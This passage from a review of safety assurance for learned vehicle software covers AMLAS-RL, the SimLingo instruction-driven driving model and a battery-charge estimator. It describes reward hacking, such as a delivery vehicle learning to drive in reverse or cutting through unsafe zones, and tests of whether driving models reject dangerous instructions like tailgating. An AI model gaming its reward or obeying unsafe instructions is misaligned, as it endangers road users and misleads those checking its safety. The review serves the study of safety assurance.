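1. **Find the cause.** Engineers replay the recorded encounter and correct one output at a time. For Tempe, they would first correct only the class, then only the tracking history, then only the braking rule. If correcting one output prevents the crash, improving that part could have helped, as far as the simulator is valid for the encounter. Several corrections may each be enough.
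2. **Limit the exposure.** The company restricts the ODD while it works on a fix, as Waymo did for floods and freeways. It then has to test that the restriction works, for instance whether its weather controls really keep cars off flooded roads.
3. **Revise the requirements.** "Detect pedestrians" becomes "detect and track pedestrians wherever they cross". A vehicle-level requirement would make the car wait until the school bus retracts its stop arm. The team also checks the hazard analysis for similar assumptions.
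4. **Collect data on the whole class of failures.** Developers may train on the recording, so the verification team needs new, hidden examples of the same kind, such as people pushing prams or shopping trolleys across unmarked roads.
5. **Change the part that failed.** If that part is the model, the developers retrain it and log the reason. If it is the planner or the instructions for remote staff, retraining the detector would only add a new source of error.
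6. **Repeat the verification.** The team tests the new case and also reruns the old scenarios with the complete software. The original recording becomes a regression test, which guards against that exact failure.
7. **Watch for recurrence.** The company counts violations and near-misses as well as crashes, separately for each software version.

The last step also needs a sample size. Waymo's 12 school-bus citations fell within 51 days, or about one every four days. If the update had changed nothing and citations arrived independently, there would have been only a 5% chance of going 13 days without one. Two weeks without a citation would therefore have been fair evidence of some improvement, but it would take about 18 weeks without one to show that the rate had fallen to a tenth of its earlier level. School holidays would not count towards either period, and a larger fleet would shorten both.

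## Case reports: learned planners, controllers and whole-vehicle models

Several of the failures on public roads arose in software that predicts, plans or chooses an action, rather than in a detector. Developers now train some of this software too, but AMLAS does not fit it well because it assumes labelled examples, and nobody can label every steering action as right or wrong. Researchers have since built safety arguments for a vehicle that learns from rewards and for a model that drives a simulated car on written instructions. Another team studied a network that estimates a car's battery charge, a useful contrast because engineers can check its estimates against a measurement.

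### A vehicle that learns from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, so that it collects more reward over time. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt AMLAS to such agents under the name AMLAS-RL. They keep the six stages but change what the team produces:

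| AMLAS | AMLAS-RL |
|---|---|
| Labels that give the right answer | A reward function that scores the result of each action |
| Development data | A training plan: the simulator, how episodes start and end, what the team records |
| Internal test data | An internal test plan |
| Verification data, hidden from the developers | A verification plan, hidden from the developers |
| A classifier or detector | A policy |

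The simulator must meet AMLAS's standards for data. It must reproduce the real vehicle's dynamics, cover the operating environment and supply the same kind of readings as the real sensors. The training plan must also return the agent to situations it would otherwise rarely encounter.

A reward gives developers less control than a label does, because the agent may earn the reward in a way nobody intended, which is called reward hacking. In one example from Imrie and colleagues, a delivery vehicle learns to always drive in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. They therefore want the development log to include the reward function, and the tests to measure safety directly instead of adding up rewards.

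The worked example is a small delivery vehicle in the Safety-Gymnasium simulator. It has to reach a goal among eight unsafe zones and one obstacle, all in random positions. A network turns 48 distance readings into a speed for each of two wheels, and the vehicle has enough energy for 250 time steps. Because the network controls the whole vehicle, the vehicle's safety requirements are also the component's.

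The agent gains reward for getting closer to the goal, loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and loses 10 for a collision. The requirements allow at most 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the reward doesn't reflect that limit, since the penalty is the same for the twenty-first step as for the first. A policy could score well by cutting through unsafe zones whenever the shortcut gains more reward than the penalty takes away.

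| Measure | Limit | Internal test (1,000 trials) | Random verification (500) | Start near obstacle (250) | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 20 per mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Missions with a collision | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle appeared to meet every requirement until the verification team started it 20 to 30 cm from the obstacle. It then reached the goal too rarely and spent too long in unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to stage 3 to revise the plans, so the example ends without an accepted vehicle.

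The arrival rates of 60.8% and 57.6% may not reflect a real difference. Their standard errors are about 2.2 and 3.1 percentage points, so both could come from the same true rate, which could be above or below 60%. If the true rate were 60.8%, the team would need about 10,000 trials for an even chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that it exceeds 60%. A simulator can easily supply these because every random layout is a new test, whereas SMIRK's team had already used all its human figures.

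The results for unsafe zones have a different weakness. The requirement sets a limit for each mission, but the team reported only averages. If the vehicle avoided the zones in three quarters of missions and spent 62 steps in them in each of the rest, the average would still be 15.5, and a quarter of missions would break the limit.

About a third of missions ended because the vehicle ran out of energy. Yet successful missions in the internal test used only 89 of the 250 steps on average, so the vehicle probably gets stuck or circles in some layouts. Grouping the results by layout might show which ones.

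For the last column of the table, the verification team ran 5,000 more trials and used them to build a Markov chain, a simplified model made up of states and the probabilities of moving between them. A program called PRISM then calculated how often the chain reaches the goal. This is a formal method, but it proves nothing about the network itself, because the probabilities are estimated from trials. The states also leave out the distance to the goal, so a vehicle about to arrive can share a state with one far away. The paper swaps the codes for colliding and arriving, so the formal properties as printed require a collision in at least 60% of missions. This is probably a misprint, since the results are sensible, but a reviewer has to look for such mistakes before relying on a formal result.

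Other reports on learned controllers cover less of the process. Imrie and colleagues report that a safety case for a controller on the Quanser QCar, a small research car, was made using only three stages of AMLAS, which were applied after the controller already existed. Paterson and colleagues describe the AI Clinician, which uses reinforcement learning to recommend doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. The main difficulty came before any training, when clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments were unsafe and how the model could contribute to them.

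### SimLingo, a model that takes instructions

*SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a single vision-language-action model that drives a car in the CARLA simulator. The model takes a front camera image, the car's speed, route directions and an instruction, and produces the path and speed the car should follow. Because one model does all of this, testers have no separate detector or planner to examine.

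In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for SimLingo. Their hazard analysis combines five functions of the system with nine driving situations, such as crossing an intersection, making a U-turn and reversing. Hazard analysis normally covers only what can go wrong, so they added "safe events", which describe what should happen after a safe instruction. They wrote two argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. The safety case needs both because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first.

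The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use in CARLA. None of the five functions has a number attached, and one is simply that the model can reject dangerous instructions. A tester therefore has no way to decide what result would be good enough. The published evidence also varies a great deal from claim to claim:

| Claim | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches its destination | Completed 67% of 220 short routes without an infraction | A required rate |
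| Matches its driving to instructions | Planned the right action for 73% of test instructions | Tests in which the car carries out the plan |
| Handles U-turns | Failed in the one example that Renz and colleagues show | Training examples of U-turns |
| Handles reversing | None | A view behind the car |
| Rejects dangerous instructions | Trained to do so, but with no published refusal rate | A large test with both dangerous and safe instructions |

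The 67% is an average over three training runs, and success varied widely by type of situation. SimLingo succeeded in 88% of the situations that called for emergency braking but in only 53% of those where it had to give way. The 53% probably comes from about ten routes, since every other model's score for giving way is a multiple of 10%. The 73% is not evidence of safety, because Renz and colleagues switched refusal off in that test and included instructions to drive into objects, so the model scored points for planning a crash when told to.

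The ability to reject dangerous instructions matters most for this kind of model, and the little evidence available is unfavourable. *Language2Drive* (2026) reports how seven systems responded to six instructions that conflict with safety, such as parking in an occupied bay, tailgating or cutting in. SimLingo responded safely to none of them, although the benchmark did not count it as obeying any of them either. LMDrive, an earlier model, responded safely to five. It may have recognised the danger or may just be worse at following instructions. The results cannot distinguish these explanations because the six cases include no matching safe requests.

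A larger test would need somebody to decide which instructions are dangerous. Yu and colleagues stress that this depends on the situation. "Speed up" may be fine on an empty road but deadly in front of a crossing. Renz and colleagues labelled the instructions in their training data automatically. They simulated the instructed path for ten time steps, apparently about 2.5 seconds, and checked for collisions while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. A manoeuvre that leads to a crash after three seconds could therefore count as safe. The method also assumes that nobody reacts to the car, whereas according to the safety case, vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. A safety case would need separate evidence that these labels are accurate before it could rely on them.

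### Battery charge, one number with a true value

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) examines how an assessor could judge a neural network that estimates a battery's state of charge, the share of its capacity that remains. If the network underestimates the charge, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and, in the worst case, release gas into the cabin.

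One proposal is to pair the network with a simple monitor that contains no machine learning and blocks the network's estimate when voltage or temperature indicates danger. Engineers can develop the monitor under ISO 26262 and apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the network. The strictest requirements then apply to the monitor, which is the easiest part to verify, but only for failures it can catch, so safety still depends partly on the network.

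Skoglund and colleagues tested how a network that other researchers had already trained handles faulty sensors. The network makes each estimate from 300 time steps of voltage, current and temperature. Each fault fixed a single bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge of the battery. The team tested both values for 62 bits of each input, or 372 faults in all. Voltage faults changed the estimates most and temperature faults least. But among the faults that fixed a bit at 0, those in temperature distorted the input data most, so engineers could not have ranked the risks from the distortion of the inputs alone.

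A simple range check would catch some of these faults, because the network receives readings scaled to between 0 and 1. If bit 12 sticks at 1, a reading of 0.7 becomes 1.4, and if bit 11 sticks at 1, a reading of 0.4 becomes 1.6. But a bit that sticks at 0 can turn every reading into almost zero, which the check would accept.

The timing of a test also matters. Holding bit 11 of the voltage at 1 had a significant effect only once the charge fell below about 44%, because the bit is already 1 for readings of 0.5 or more. A test that stopped at half charge would have missed the fault.

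The experiment's main advantage is that the true charge can be measured, but Skoglund and colleagues made little use of it. They compared each faulty estimate with the network's own estimate without the fault, so a fault that brought the estimate closer to the truth would still count as an error. They also reported the size of each difference but not its direction, although underestimates are the dangerous ones. The data come from discharging, whereas overcharging happens while the battery charges. They consider the results illustrative for charging too, and leave tests of the monitor to later work. A more useful test for the safety case would measure how far each estimate falls below the true charge and compare that with a limit.

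### Requirements, right answers and divisible inputs

| | Delivery vehicle | SimLingo | Battery estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the team state a component requirement? | Yes, for whole missions | In words, but so far without numbers | Yes, as a limit on the error |
| Does each test have a right answer? | For the outcome, not for each action | Often not, since several responses may be acceptable | Yes, the measured charge |
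| Can the team divide the inputs into classes? | Starting layouts, but not everything that follows | Road situations, but not all possible wording | Yes, for example by temperature, charge and battery age |

A team could agree on the numbers SimLingo lacks, but the missing right answers are a harder problem. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one option, which is to argue that a system is no worse than an existing one. The team could compare SimLingo with careful human drivers who receive the same instructions. Lee and colleagues note that such arguments are weaker than traditional ones, partly because the existing system often has no formal certification either.

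Dividing the inputs poses a different problem for each of the two driving systems. Testers can choose where the delivery vehicle starts, but its own actions determine which situations it meets next. A better policy may therefore reach places that an earlier one never did, so testers cannot assume that the old layouts still cover its behaviour. SimLingo also takes open-ended language as input. Renz and colleagues tried the instruction "I really like my dog", which testers working from a list of driving situations would not have thought of, and the car still chose a valid path.

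Most of these difficulties do not apply to the battery estimator, but its classes still need data. Skoglund and colleagues chose a network that performs well at 25°C, so their results provide no evidence about a battery in winter.

### Criticisms of AMLAS and its authors' replies

In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) argue that AMLAS is demanding to apply because the evidence is complex and expensive to produce, and because teams must do most of the work by hand when few software tools exist. They also think that AMLAS concentrates too much on development and does not fully deal with systems that learn or adapt in service. Chen and colleagues work at the University of Warwick and at Wayve, where Renz and colleagues developed SimLingo.

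SMIRK's safety case was large even for one pedestrian on an empty road, which supports the complaint about effort. But much of that work would be necessary under any method, because someone still has to collect images of pedestrians and test the detector on them. Chen and colleagues' alternative may not take less work. It divides a vehicle's life into 15 steps and examines each from six angles, including people, tools and methods, which gives 90 groups of claims before anyone adds evidence. They hope to manage this with spreadsheets and automatic diagrams.

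Paterson and colleagues agree that developers and safety engineers need practical tools. Yu and colleagues mention several attempts to use language models to generate safety cases or find gaps in them. Such tools could save time drafting and updating the argument, but they would not replace the tests.

On AMLAS's emphasis on development, Paterson and colleagues point to stage 6, which requires monitoring in service. Part of this monitoring continuously checks the component against its safety requirements, and the rest looks for changes in the surroundings or the organisation that make those requirements out of date. In their example, an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer could, in use, correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on its map. The original hazard analysis had not included this error, so the team went back to stage 1. Paterson and colleagues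 accept that AMLAS needs further work to cover reinforcement learning and to keep safety evidence valid throughout a system's life.

Their main lesson from applying AMLAS is that machine-learning teams too often ask whether a technology is safe instead of whether the system using it is safe. They therefore want teams to combine AMLAS with wider guidance, such as ISO 21448 for road vehicles.

They also list the choice of precise measures for safety requirements as an open question. The delivery vehicle shows why this choice matters, since its team set a limit for each mission and then checked an average.

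There is still little evidence on whether AMLAS makes components safer. The published cases show that teams can follow it and that it sometimes exposes a problem, as it did with the delivery vehicle. None compares a component developed with AMLAS to one developed without it. Paterson and colleagues are running further case studies, from which they expect qualitative insights into how feasible the method is and how clear the resulting safety cases are.
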